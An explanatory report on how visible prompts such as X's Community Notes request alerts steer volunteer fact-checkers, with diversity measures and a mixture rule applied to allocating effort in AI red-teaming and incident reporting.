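# How visible prompts steer volunteer checking: evidence from crowdsourced fact-checking and its use in AI red-teaming and incident reporting

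## Who chooses what gets checked

In volunteer checking, people choose to examine claims, products or systems, and mostly pick their own targets. The best-known online form is crowdsourced fact-checking, in which a platform's users add context to misleading posts. In two newer forms, outsiders probe AI systems for harmful behaviour, and members of the public and editors record harm that AI systems have caused. Organisers can seldom give volunteers orders, so they rely on prompts, such as an alert on a post, a list of requests, a page of suggested topics or a bounty for a certain kind of flaw. The best evidence on how such prompts shift effort between subjects comes from Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social media platform X (formerly Twitter).

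### More targets than checkers

*Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of X requested notes on 2.4 million different posts between July 2024 and May 2025. The programme's public data, going back to its start in 2021, contained only about 1.8 million notes. This comparison overstates the need for notes because many requests were probably mistaken or frivolous, but it also understates the need because it leaves out misleading posts that nobody asked about. *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (Pilarski and Pröllochs, 2026) starts from the same shortage, noting that checkers, professional or not, have too little time to verify most content.

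No one assigns this work. Contributors write about what they happen to see, know something about or find irritating, and many sensible individual choices can concentrate on the same few subjects. For *The trust consensus paradox*, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, sorted roughly 27,000 notes by subject. Fewer than half dealt with hard news, and 22% with politics and conflict. ISD takes this as a sign that the system struggles to prioritise the most consequential falsehoods. The percentages alone cannot establish that, because they need to be compared with the share of misleading posts, or of harm, that politics accounts for. They also depend on who defines the categories. Pilarski and Pröllochs, who classified the posts and allowed each to have several topics, found that about half of all notes concerned politics and government.

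The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued in a 1971 essay, *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it. He wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", so somebody has to ration that attention among competing sources. Simon concluded that a new information system relieves an organisation only if it absorbs more information than it passes on, which a feed of all 2.4 million requested posts would not do.

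Rationing attention usually means making some things stand out. Psychologists call a stimulus salient when it draws attention by contrasting with its surroundings or with what the observer expected. Economists, including Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, add that when people choose, they give too much weight to whichever feature of an option contrasts most with the alternatives. A *salience cue* is anything in an interface or instruction that makes one possible target stand out from the others.

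### How a note reaches the public

New contributors to Community Notes start by rating other people's notes and can write their own once their ratings have proved reliable. According to X, they can then leave a note on any post. A note is a short text that explains what is misleading and cites a source. At first only other contributors can see it, and they rate it Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful.

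A majority of favourable ratings does not suffice for publication. The algorithm converts the three answers into 1, 0.5 and 0 and fits a model to the record of who rated what. In its basic form the model is:

predicted rating = *m* + *a* + *h* + (*v* × *s*)

Here *m* is the average of all ratings, *a* is the rater's generosity, *v* the rater's viewpoint, *s* the note's slant and *h* the note's helpfulness score. The algorithm infers viewpoints from past ratings alone, but *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) points out that in practice these viewpoints line up closely with the political left and right. If left-leaning raters like a note and right-leaning raters dislike it, *v* × *s* accounts for the pattern and *h* stays low. Only approval that viewpoint cannot explain raises *h*, and X publishes the note when *h* passes 0.4, the threshold given in *Threats to the sustainability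 of Community Notes on X* (2025).

Gong and Wu (2026), in *Effects of Request Alerts on the Diversity and Visibility of Community Notes*, traced the history of 2.1 million notes and found that 83.1% had never left the initial status, "needs more ratings". Disagreement among raters is one reason, and a shortage of raters is another. The model contains a fixed penalty that pulls *h* towards zero, and a handful of ratings cannot overcome it. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system at X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a note needs about ten ratings in practice, and that 54% of the notes still waiting in June 2026 had fewer.

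Raters therefore also have to choose which notes to rate, and X steers that choice too. An older version of X's guide *Needs Your Help ranking* describes a tab of up to ten posts whose notes could use ratings. Recent posts that were expected to get many likes and reposts were more likely to appear there. Notes containing words such as "scam" or "dropship" were less likely to appear, because contributors had complained that such notes overwhelmed the tab. So even when someone writes a note on an obscure subject, it can fail because too few people rate it.

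### The request button and the alert

The request function let people outside the programme influence what contributors see. According to X's pilot-era guide, *Request a Note*, a user with a verified phone number opens the menu on a post and taps "Request Community Note". Each account could at first make five requests a day. This limit would rise if the requests led to helpful notes and fall if people did not agree that the posts needed one.

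When requests on a post reached a threshold, X displayed a *request alert* beneath the post for 24 hours. If the post was less than a day old, it also appeared in a separate timeline of requests. The threshold was five requests for posts with up to 125,000 views. Above that, it was one request for every 25,000 views, so a post with a million views needed 40. Chuai and colleagues found that only 6.3% of requested posts ever collected five requests, although those posts accounted for 52.6% of all requests.

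Only *top writers* see the alerts. To qualify, a contributor must have at least ten more notes rated helpful than rated not helpful, and this surplus must be at least 4% of all the notes they have written. Someone with 200 notes, of which 15 were rated helpful and 4 not helpful, has a surplus of 11, or 5.5%, and qualifies. With 300 notes, the same surplus would be under 4%. Miller and colleagues report that 3.5% of the human writers active in June 2026 met the standard. Pilarski and Pröllochs calculate that top writers produced 19% of notes in the year to May 2025.

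Published accounts disagree on two details, the function's start date and the minimum number of requests. Pilarski and Pröllochs date the function to 24 June 2024, while Gong and Wu, who cite X's announcement, and Chuai and colleagues give 18 July. A limited trial before the announcement would explain the difference, but none of them reports one. Pilarski and Pröllochs also apply a minimum of four requests to data that end in May 2025, but X's pilot text gave five, and Gong and Wu report that X lowered it to four on 26 June 2025. If five is right for the earlier period, Pilarski and Pröllochs counted some posts as alerted when top writers saw no alert or saw one later.

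The current threshold for an alert depends on who is asking as well as on how many people ask. Gong and Wu note that after changing the threshold to four, X also began to consider a requester helpfulness score. Miller and colleagues explain that this score is based on the outcomes of a person's earlier requests. The number of requests is therefore no longer enough to tell whether a post carried an alert.

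User requests now guide AI note writers as well as people. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. AI writers draw candidate posts from feeds that X builds from formal requests and looser signals, such as a user asking X's chatbot Grok whether a post is true. In June 2026 the narrowest feed, which required several formal requests, averaged 428 posts a day, and the widest about 24,000. During the trial that Li and Bakker ran from November 2025 to January 2026, an AI writer could work on a post only after enough users had flagged it, whereas human contributors could write whenever they noticed something. In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note on flagged content and contributors refine it through ratings and suggestions (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026).

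Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. Human choice still matters a good deal. Miller and colleagues found that on 30% of the posts with a helpful note, no AI writer had proposed a note.

Meta has copied the arrangement, with variations, on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its *Community Notes* also has a request button, and contributors can see the posts users nominate in a dedicated place. Meta does not describe any requirement like top-writer status for seeing them. Contributors may choose a post from that list or find one themselves. Human writers on X have the same choice, with or without an alert.

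### The same choice in AI testing and incident reporting

*Red-teaming* means deliberately probing an AI system to find harmful or unwanted behaviour. A developer might give a Brazilian nurse two weeks' access to an unreleased chatbot, along with a page of instructions that mentions weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The nurse could spend the two weeks trying to extract a recipe for a toxin, because the page begins with weapons. Or the nurse could test whether the chatbot gives wrong doses for children when a parent asks in Portuguese, which perhaps no other tester is equipped to notice. The developer may want both, but time spent on one leaves less for the other.

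Some developers also run a *bug bounty*, a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws that fall within published terms. The terms and price list act as salience cues, but they also create a financial incentive. If the best-paid category receives many reports, it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the payment and how much from the category simply being mentioned.

An *incident report* is a record that an AI system was involved in a harm or near harm. Different people decide what to report and what to record. A mother whose son's school has accused him of cheating, based on an AI detector, has to decide whether that counts as an incident and whether reporting it is worth an evening. An editor at an incident database with an hour left to work might have to choose between the tenth news story about a faked video of a celebrity and a paragraph in a regional newspaper about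 a benefits system that wrongly stopped a dozen payments. The celebrity story is easier to document because it has more links and detail, but the benefits story may be the only record of its kind of failure.

AI red-teaming and incident reporting differ from Community Notes in what organisers can count, which matters to anyone borrowing its methods. Posts on X exist before anyone checks them, and the platform can count them. Red-teamers look for failures that nobody has yet seen, and no list exists of unreported incidents. Organisers can count attempts and reports, but they have to estimate how many failures and incidents were missed.

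### Demand cues, gap cues and assignment

A *demand cue* shows volunteers what many other people want checked or are already looking at. One clear example is the request alert. Gong and Wu, drawing on research into interface design, describe it as a hybrid because it both directs the eye to a post and shows the writer that other people are concerned. A list of trending jailbreaks (prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards) would do the same for red-teamers.

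A *gap cue* shows volunteers what has received too little checking. One example would be a panel showing note writers which languages have the largest number of widely read posts without notes. Another would be a red-teaming dashboard that ranked risk categories from fewest attempts to most. Gap cues are harder to build than demand cues, which need only a counter, because the organiser must list the categories and judge how much checking each should get. Pilarski and Pröllochs come close to proposing a gap cue when they suggest that platforms monitor worrying posts that remain unchecked and languages that contributors neglect.

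Public demand for a check is easy to confuse with the lack of one, since a post that thousands of people want checked may also be unchecked. The pilot rule measured only demand, although Gong and Wu describe alerts as signals of "unmet demand". It counted requests and views but ignored notes that contributors had already proposed, so a post with three notes awaiting ratings could still carry an alert. The distinction matters because public demand follows public attention, and Gong and Wu found that alerts moved writers' effort towards politics, already the largest category.

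With *direct assignment*, unlike either kind of cue, the organiser chooses the target and gives the task to a particular person. One way to tell them apart is by what happens when someone ignores the prompt. A top writer who ignores an alert loses nothing, while a contractor who ignores an assignment to test a chatbot's medical advice in Portuguese has failed to do the job. Bounties lie in between, since a researcher who ignores the price list gives up only the money. The feeds for AI writers on X are closer to assignment than the alerts are, because the software may decline any post in its feed but cannot look for posts outside it.

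An organiser who assigns tasks knows before anyone starts how much checking each category is meant to receive, although volunteers who dislike their assignments may leave. A cue only makes a volunteer more or less likely to choose a given target. Its effect on coverage depends on how many people follow it and what they would have checked otherwise, and the organiser has to measure both.

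## Measuring concentration and calculating what a cue will do to it

An organiser can tell whether a cue has spread volunteers' checking more widely or narrowed it by measuring how concentrated the checking was before and after. The organiser can also work out the likely effect in advance, using the same measure and estimates of how many people will follow the cue and where it will send them.

### From a pile of reports to one number

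Suppose volunteer red-teamers send a developer 100 reports about a chatbot: 50 on cyberattacks, 30 on weapons, 15 on self-harm and 5 on wrong medical advice. The categories' shares, written *s*, are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. *Concentration* is the sum of their squares:

0.50² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365

Simpson (1949), in *Measurement of Diversity*, interpreted this sum as the probability that two items picked at random belong to the same group. Two of these reports picked at random therefore have a 36.5% chance of being in the same category. The sum reaches its maximum of 1 when every report falls in one category. It is lowest when all categories have equal shares, where it equals one divided by the number of categories, here 0.25. Economists apply the same formula to firms' market shares to judge how far a few firms dominate an industry.

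The reciprocal of 0.365 is easier to picture. It is 2.74, the *effective number of categories*, which means the reports are as concentrated as if volunteers had divided them equally among 2.74 categories. The ecologist Lou Jost recommends this conversion in *Entropy and diversity* (2006) because it behaves as people expect. Doubling the number of equally common species in a forest from eight to sixteen doubles the effective number, but raises Shannon entropy, a popular index, only from 3 to 4 bits.

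Small batches of reports tend to look more concentrated than they should. Simpson's correction replaces each squared share with *n*(*n* − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1), where *n* is the number of reports in the category and *N* is the total. For 20 reports split 10, 6, 3 and 1, the plain formula again gives an effective number of 2.74, but the corrected one gives 3.02. For the original 100 reports, the correction only raises the effective number from 2.74 to 2.79. Without it, a 20-report pilot could look narrower than last year's archive just because it is smaller. The correction assumes that reports are independent, which is doubtful if one keen volunteer sent eight of the 20.

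Squaring gives most of the weight to the largest categories. If the volunteers who wrote the five medical reports had written about self-harm instead, the effective number would fall only from 2.74 to 2.63, even though nobody would be checking medical advice. Other formulas in the same family weight categories differently. One based on Shannon entropy, which Jost prefers because it favours neither common nor rare groups, gives 3.13 for the original reports, and a count of categories with at least one report gives 4. Leinster's *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) warns that a scientist might, consciously or not, choose whichever measure best supports the desired conclusion. The organiser should therefore choose the formula before looking at the results, and publish the shares alongside the number.

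### How the category list changes the answer

The effective number depends heavily on how the organiser draws the categories. Jost notes that dividing every group into two equal halves doubles it. Dividing just one group can also change it a lot. If the developer splits cyberattacks into "writing malware" and "finding vulnerabilities", with 25 reports each, the effective number rises from 2.74 to 4.17, even though the volunteers did nothing differently. Comparisons over time are valid only if the list of categories stays the same, or if someone re-sorts the old reports whenever it changes.

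A short list of categories can hide concentration within one of them. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from AI, sorts incidents into seven domains and divides these into 24 subdomains. According to the repository's *Incident overview*, the domain "AI system safety, failures and limitations" has the second-most reported incidents. But the repository's *AI Incident Tracker* shows that the overwhelming majority of these belong to a single subdomain, "lack of capability or robustness". Someone who looked only at the seven domains would think that all of "AI system safety, failures and limitations" was well covered.

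People disagree more about where a report belongs when the list of categories is longer. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that incident categories overlap and that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. They leave open whether a list can be complete and free of overlaps without becoming too coarse to be useful. For example, a report that a chatbot gave a teenager bad advice about treating a self-inflicted wound could count as self-harm or as wrong medical advice. The organiser can count it as half a report in each category, so that the shares still add up to one. The organiser can also have two people sort a sample independently to see how often they disagree. Gong and Wu used a similar check when reducing 239 machine-generated topics to seven categories. Two researchers sorted the topics separately and then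 discussed every disagreement.

Every list also leaves something out. The red-teamers in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) often reused collections of test prompts with ready-made harm categories (one collection had 14) and judged the diversity of their own tests by those categories. They overlooked risks outside them. An "other" category helps if somebody reads what goes into it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a list of AI techniques drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots.

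The unit of counting matters as much as the categories. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 5,499 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public archive, as of March 2026, covering only 1,366 distinct incidents. Shares of reports therefore partly measure how many articles journalists wrote about each incident. Counting incidents avoids this, but incidents vary enormously in size. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues searched the database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. When they estimated the number of harmful conversations behind each entry, the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because of two entries that described whole groups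 of users or chatbots.

### What to compare the shares with

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the main aim of red-teaming as a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". That does not imply equal effort on every category of harm. A developer would be foolish to spend as much time on a chatbot's rude jokes as on its advice about drug doses, even though equal shares would give the highest effective number. The organiser needs a target share for each category and can set it in several defensible ways.

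One possible target is *exposure*, which Mengesha and colleagues define as the opportunity for harm to occur. If three times as many people ask a chatbot about medicines as about investments, medicines get three times the checking. Another is expected harm, which also accounts for how often things go wrong and how badly. The two can diverge quickly. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. If nothing else had changed, a target based on exposure would triple the checking of this category relative to the others, while one based on the number of bad responses would increase it by about 70%. Both figures are rough because they assume that rates OpenAI published for ChatGPT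 hold for other chatbots.

Expected harm is closer to what most organisers care about, but it is harder to estimate, and the categories may not help. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* explains that the MIT domains describe types of risk and have no specific categories for harms such as death or financial loss. The database's classification tool therefore rates the severity of harm separately.

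A third approach sets a minimum for each category. It suits work meant for discovery, because the organiser usually learns more from the first few reports on a neglected subject than from the fifty-first on a familiar one. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026) set both a minimum and a maximum. The researchers wrote 120 test scenarios for each area of risk and checked that every type of attack made up 15 to 25% of them, or 18 to 30 scenarios. They also measured how similar the scenarios' wording was, since 20 near-copies of one attack would meet the minimum without testing much. A team can easily impose such limits on scenarios it writes itself, but an organiser working with volunteers can only watch for categories that fall below the minimum and try to attract people to them.

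When the organiser has a target share *t* for every category, a single number can express how well the actual shares match:

match = 1 / (sum of *s*² / *t*)

The match is 1 when every share equals its target and falls as they diverge. With equal targets, it is the effective number divided by the number of categories, or 2.74 / 4 = 0.68 for the red-team reports. The same calculation works for Gong and Wu's data or any other set of shares. *Hill numbers for organisms and observers in space* (2026) sets out the general version, in which the researcher chooses what to measure diversity against. If the developer thinks that 60% of the expected harm lies in cyberattacks, 25% in weapons, 10% in self-harm and 5% in medical advice, the match is 0.95, and the volunteers' apparently lopsided effort looks about right.

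### How individuals can diversify while the group concentrates

Three volunteers write four notes each. One writes only on health, one only on science and one only on politics. Each subject has a third of the notes, so the sum of squared shares is 0.33 and the effective number of subjects is 3. A cue then leads the health and science volunteers to write two of their four notes on politics instead. Each of them now covers two subjects rather than one, but the group's total is two notes on health, two on science and eight on politics. The sum of squares rises to 0.50 and the effective number falls to 2.

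Jost's method shows both changes on the same scale. Averaging the three volunteers' individual sums of squares and taking the reciprocal gives the effective number of subjects for the typical individual, which rises from 1 to 1.5. Dividing the group's effective number by this one shows how different the volunteers are from one another. The ratio falls from 3 to 1.33, on a scale where 3 means that no two volunteers share a subject and 1 means that all three have the same mix. If the organiser asked, two of the three volunteers would truthfully say that the cue had led them to try something new.

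Gong and Wu found this pattern among top writers who responded to request alerts, and Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) had already described it in online shopping. In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, they used simulated customers to show that recommendations can introduce each person to new products while steering many of them to the same ones. The pattern does not always appear. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated eight recommendation systems using real records of Amazon purchases and music listening. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items are equally popular and close to 1 when a few account for nearly everything. On the Amazon data, one system raised the coefficient across all customers from 0.71 when nobody followed its recommendations to 0.95 when everyone did. On the music data, listeners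 who relied more on recommendations ended up with much more varied histories, but concentration across the whole group changed little.

### The mixture rule

The effect of a cue on the group depends on two quantities. The *uptake*, *a*, is the share of all contributions that volunteers make in response to the cue. The cued shares, *d*, describe how those contributions divide among the categories. If the remaining contributions divide as they did before, each category's new share is a weighted average:

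new share = (1 − *a*) × *s* + *a* × *d*

Fleder and Hosanagar use the same rule for shoppers, who accept a recommendation with some fixed probability and otherwise buy what they would have bought anyway. Squaring the new shares, adding them up and subtracting the old sum of squares gives the change in concentration:

change = 2*a* × (sum of *s* × *d* − sum of *s*²) + *a*² × (sum of (*d* − *s*)²)

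When uptake is small, *a*² is tiny, so the first term determines whether concentration rises or falls. It rises if the sum of *s* × *d* exceeds the sum of *s*², and falls if it is smaller. Both sums are averages of the categories' current shares. The sum of *s*² averages them over the reports volunteers write unprompted, and the sum of *s* × *d* averages them over the reports volunteers write because of the cue. So a cue concentrates effort when it sends people to categories that are already more popular, on average, than the ones they would have chosen themselves.

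The table shows the results of applying the rule to the developer's 100 reports, with an uptake of 0.2. The demand cue could be a list of the most discussed jailbreaks, and the gap cue could be a dashboard that puts the least-tested categories first.

| Category | No cue | Demand cue: cued shares | Demand cue: result | Gap cue: cued shares | Gap cue: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 50% | 70% | 54% | 10% | 42% |
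| Weapons | 30% | 20% | 28% | 20% | 28% |
| Self-harm | 15% | 8% | 13.6% | 30% | 18% |
| Medical advice | 5% | 2% | 4.4% | 40% | 12% |
| Effective number | 2.74 | | 2.56 | | 3.32 |

The sum of *s* × *d* is 0.423 for the demand cue, above the 0.365 the volunteers produced unprompted, so concentration rises. It is 0.175 for the gap cue, so concentration falls. An uptake of 0.2 is plausible for a prominent cue because 19% of the notes in Gong and Wu's sample were on posts with an alert, although the writers would no doubt have chosen some of those posts anyway.

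Because the second term in the formula is never negative, more uptake of a gap cue helps only up to a point. Under this gap cue, the effective number peaks at almost 4 when uptake is about 0.6. If every volunteer followed the cue, the effective number would drop back to 3.33, hardly better than at an uptake of 0.2, because too many volunteers would be checking medical advice and too few would be checking cyberattacks.

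Whether either cue improves coverage still depends on the target. If the target is equal shares, the demand cue lowers the match from 0.68 to 0.64 and the gap cue raises it to 0.83. If the target is the developer's estimates of expected harm (60, 25, 10 and 5%), the demand cue raises the match from 0.95 to 0.98 and the gap cue lowers it to 0.82. A developer who trusts those estimates should prefer the demand cue, at least if the medical category still receives enough reports to reveal serious problems.

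It is easy to put the wrong numbers into the rule. The cued shares describe how volunteers respond to the cue, which can differ from what the organiser displays. For example, a dashboard might give all four categories equal space while nearly everyone who uses it clicks on cyberattacks. *s* describes what volunteers would be doing now without the cue. If the news has changed, last month's shares are only a rough guide to this, and a randomised test gives a better estimate.

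### Displaced and added effort

So far the total has stayed at 100 reports, so each report prompted by the cue replaced another one, which is called *displacement*. Fleder and Hosanagar's basic model also keeps the total fixed, because each customer buys exactly one product at every step, though their simulation also lets customers buy nothing. A cue might instead prompt people to write additional reports.

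The distinction can decide whether a small category gains or loses reports. With full displacement, the demand cue reduces the reports on medical advice from 5 to 4.4. (Fractions of a report are averages over many batches.) If the cue instead adds 25 reports to the original 100, 2% of the added reports, or half a report, concern medical advice, and the category rises to 5.5. Because 5.5 out of 125 is also 4.4%, the shares are the same in both cases, and so the effective number is the same too. An organiser who looks only at shares therefore cannot tell whether the cue displaced reports or added them.

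Most real cues probably both add new reports and displace others. Suppose that volunteers write 25 reports in response to the demand cue and that 10 of these replace other reports, drawn from all categories in proportion to their size. Medical advice then gains half a report and loses half a report, so it stays at 5. A category gains reports as long as the fraction of cued reports that replace others is smaller than *d* / *s*. That limit is 0.02 / 0.05, or 40%, for medical advice, 53% for self-harm and 67% for weapons. Cyberattacks gain reports even if every cued report replaces another. A demand cue can therefore raise concentration and still increase checking in every category, provided that most of the effort is new.

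This matters more than the effective number to an organiser who judges results by a minimum number of reports per category. If the time available for reading reports is fixed, however, extra submissions may only move the displacement to the review stage, because reviewers will have less time for each report.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule assumes that displaced effort comes from all categories in proportion to their size. If the 20 reports displaced by the demand cue had all been about cyberattacks, the result would be 44, 34, 16.6 and 5.4 reports, and the effective number would rise to 2.94 instead of falling to 2.56. This could happen if only the cyberattack specialists looked at the list of jailbreaks. The organiser therefore needs to know which volunteers follow a cue, as well as how many.

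The calculation also assumes that uptake stays the same whatever the cue asks for. Volunteers may be much less willing to follow a gap cue into subjects they know nothing about. At an uptake of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the gap cue in the table raises the effective number only to 2.88. Uptake may also fall as the novelty wears off, so a figure from the first week is a poor basis for forecasting the first year.

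Finally, the mixture rule leaves out feedback from results to later cues. Many demand cues create this feedback. A list of popular targets, for example, attracts the activity that keeps those targets on the list. Fleder and Hosanagar studied a system that always recommends whichever of two products has sold more. If 90% of customers would choose product A unaided and a quarter of purchases follow the recommendation, A ends up with about 93% of sales. When the unaided preference is weaker, the outcome depends on chance. If 60% prefer A and a quarter of purchases still follow the recommendation, A's share settles at 70% if it gets ahead early and at 45% if its rival does. The mixture rule gives both figures correctly but does not determine which will occur.

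Barlacchi and colleagues retrained their recommendation systems on the simulated choices every month for two years. Users who followed more recommendations made more varied choices at first, but at every rate of adoption each user's choices became less varied over time. The recommendations may not account for all of this decline, because even when the simulated users chose for themselves, 80% of their options were items already popular overall or with that user. Still, a cue that seems to broaden volunteers' interests in its first month may not be doing so a year later. An organiser who recalculates the cue from new results should recalculate the shares at the same time.

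## What request alerts did to fact-checking on Community Notes

Request alerts seem to have drawn top writers towards politics, which already had more notes than any other subject. They also prompted some notes that would otherwise have come later or not at all, and notes written under an alert reached the public more often than others. The evidence comes from three non-experimental studies of the feature's first year, from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Pilarski and Pröllochs have the best evidence that alerts changed what writers did, but did not test whether the effect differed between subjects. The other two studies, by Gong and Wu and by Chuai and colleagues, compared subjects but could not fully separate the effect of an alert from the effect of the kind of post that attracts one.

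### What people requested and what writers checked

Pilarski and Pröllochs compared 558,190 requests with the same number of notes that called a post misleading. They used a language model to label each post's language and topics. A post could have several topics, so the topic shares add up to more than 100%.

| | Share of requests | Share of notes |
|---|---|---|
| **Topic** | | |
| Politics and government | 57.98% | 50.65% |
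| Social issues and activism | 21.14% | 18.99% |
| Sports, entertainment and celebrity | 18.73% | 22.67% |
| Economy and business | 14.75% | 14.12% |
| Crime and law enforcement | 13.01% | 11.76% |
| Health and medicine | 11.46% | 10.06% |
| War and armed conflict | 7.67% | 8.77% |
| Science and technology | 6.30% | 7.44% |
| **Language** | | |
| English | 75.56% | 56.48% |
| Japanese | 8.39% | 9.91% |
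| Spanish | 4.51% | 10.54% |
| Portuguese | 3.97% | 5.34% |
| French | 1.47% | 6.01% |

Requests leaned further towards politics than notes did, but the biggest gap was in language. The concentration formula gives an effective number of about 1.7 languages for requests and between 2.8 and 2.9 for notes, depending on how the remaining notes divide among smaller languages. Alerts that follow requests could therefore narrow the range of languages more than the range of subjects, but none of the three studies measured this. Gong and Wu analysed only English material, as did Chuai and colleagues, and Pilarski and Pröllochs did not estimate the effect of alerts for each language.

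Requests also went to more popular posts. The average request concerned a post with 4.8 million views, compared with 2.2 million for the average note, and requested posts came from accounts with about twice as many followers. These averages count a post again for every sampled request it received, so a few very popular posts have a large effect on them. The topic shares also describe the average request, whereas a post carries only one alert however many people ask. Among the English posts with at least five requests that Chuai and colleagues studied, X labelled 37% as political. The different labelling probably explains part of the gap between that figure and 58%, and counting posts rather than requests may explain some of the rest.

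What people appear to want checked also depends on how they can ask. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sampled 169,137 exchanges in which X users publicly asked Grok a question between March and May 2025. Only 38% concerned politics, and most of the questions were not in English. The comparison with note requests is loose, because only 17.8% of the questions asked Grok to verify something. Still, a platform that used questions to a chatbot to judge what people want checked might send note writers to rather different posts than note requests would.

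### Alerts often came after the notes

An alert can prompt a note only if it appears before the note is written. Chuai and colleagues examined 98,685 English posts with at least five requests, the number they took as the threshold for an alert. The median time from posting to the fifth request was 13.4 hours, but the median time to a note was only 8.2 hours (7.8 for top writers and 8.8 for other contributors).

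Just over half of these posts (53.6%) received a note, but only 12.1% had one that a top writer submitted after the fifth request. Chuai and colleagues treat these as the notes that an alert may have prompted. (One sentence in their introduction gives 12.1% as a share of the posts with notes, but elsewhere the paper gives it as a share of all the requested posts.) The share of posts with notes that alerts actually prompted is probably lower. The researchers could not check the ten-note surplus that X requires of top writers, so they counted anyone with at least 4% of notes rated helpful, which included many people who never saw an alert. Some writers who did see one would have written a note anyway.

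Pilarski and Pröllochs report different timing. In their sample, alerts appeared an average of 4.5 hours after the post, and notes an average of 11.4 hours after it. The two results are compatible because the samples differ. Chuai and colleagues included posts that took days to collect five requests, by which time an alert was of little use. Pilarski and Pröllochs included only posts that qualified for an alert within 24 hours and received a note within four days. Alerts therefore arrived in time on many of the posts that carried one, but many other posts gathered requests too slowly for alerts to help.

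### Did the alerts prompt notes?

Only top writers see alerts, so Pilarski and Pröllochs could compare them with other contributors on the same post. A post may attract more notes in its eighth hour because a celebrity has shared it or because the story has reached the evening news. Those events affect both groups, so if top writers speed up relative to the others once the alert appears, the alert is a plausible cause.

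They applied this idea to 19,868 posts, on which top writers had written 5,232 notes and other contributors 28,345. Their statistical model gives each post its own rate of note writing, which can rise and fall as the post ages. For top writers the model is, in effect:

top writers' rate = other contributors' rate × 0.73 × alert effect

Without an alert, top writers produced notes at a rate 27% below that of other contributors, a ratio of 0.73. An alert in a post's first six hours multiplied their rate by 1.16, one between six and twelve hours by 1.47, and a later one by 1.79. Multiplying 0.73 by these figures puts top writers about 15% below other contributors after an early alert and about 31% above them after a late one.

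The average increase across all alerts was 32% (95% confidence interval 6% to 64%). The effect of early alerts was small enough that it could be due to chance. Pilarski and Pröllochs suggest that late alerts work best because they point to posts where demand is still unmet. In the first few hours, top writers may find a popular post without an alert.

Notes do the most good early, when most people see the post, but ISD found a median delay of 15.6 hours before a helpful note appeared. Chuai and colleagues recommend speeding up alerts by requiring fewer requests when they come from people whose earlier requests were good, as X has since begun to do. This would send more alerts in the first six hours, when their measured effect was weakest. The change could still be worthwhile if it led to earlier alerts on posts that top writers would otherwise have missed. The average effect of early alerts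 in the pilot is weak evidence about those posts, because they had no early alert.

The 32% is an increase in the rate of note writing, which does not mean that alerts produced 32% more notes. The sample includes only posts that received at least one note, so it leaves out alerted posts that nobody wrote about. Within the sample, the model cannot show whether an alert prompted a note or only made it appear sooner.

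The estimate also assumes that, without an alert, the ratio between the two groups' rates would have stayed the same as posts aged. If top writers tend to return to older posts more than other contributors do, the estimated effect of late alerts would include some of that habit. The groups may also affect each other. Contributors can see notes that others have proposed, so when an alert leads a top writer to propose a note, another contributor may decide not to write one, which would widen the gap between the groups without increasing the total number of notes.

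### Which subjects gained

X does not publish who saw which alert, so Gong and Wu inferred it. They treated a note as alerted if its writer qualified as a top writer at that moment, the post had at least five requests, and the writer submitted the note within 24 hours of the fifth. This gave them 14,827 alerted notes by 1,034 people. They kept only English notes and only writers with at least five notes with an alert and five without. This left 318 writers, who had written 10,432 notes with an alert and 44,442 without. Most of the notes without an alert were written between the writer's first and last alerted notes, so the two groups cover similar periods.

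Old view counts are not publicly available, so the researchers could not apply the higher threshold for popular posts. As a result, some of the notes they counted as alerted were on popular posts that had no alert.

To measure how far writers strayed from their usual subjects, Gong and Wu combined all the English notes on each post and converted the text into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. They then compared the embedding for each new note with the average for the writer's previous five:

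topic shift = 1 − cosine similarity (new note, average of previous five)

A topic shift near 0 means that the new note closely resembles the writer's recent work, and higher values mean less resemblance. Notes without alerts clustered near 0 and around 0.45, while alerted notes clustered only around 0.45. Gong and Wu conclude that alerts led individual writers to check more diverse content.

That conclusion needs qualification because topic shift measures how far a note departs from the writer's last five, which is a poor measure of the writer's overall range. A writer who alternated between football and tax policy would score highly every time without trying a third subject. The cluster near 0 may also come largely from repetitive work. When a writer's last five notes all concerned what Gong and Wu call policy violations, such as scams, altered media and clickbait, another note of that kind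 had a topic shift close to 0. If few people request notes on repeated gambling adverts, alerted notes will lack this cluster even if alerts don't widen writers' interests.

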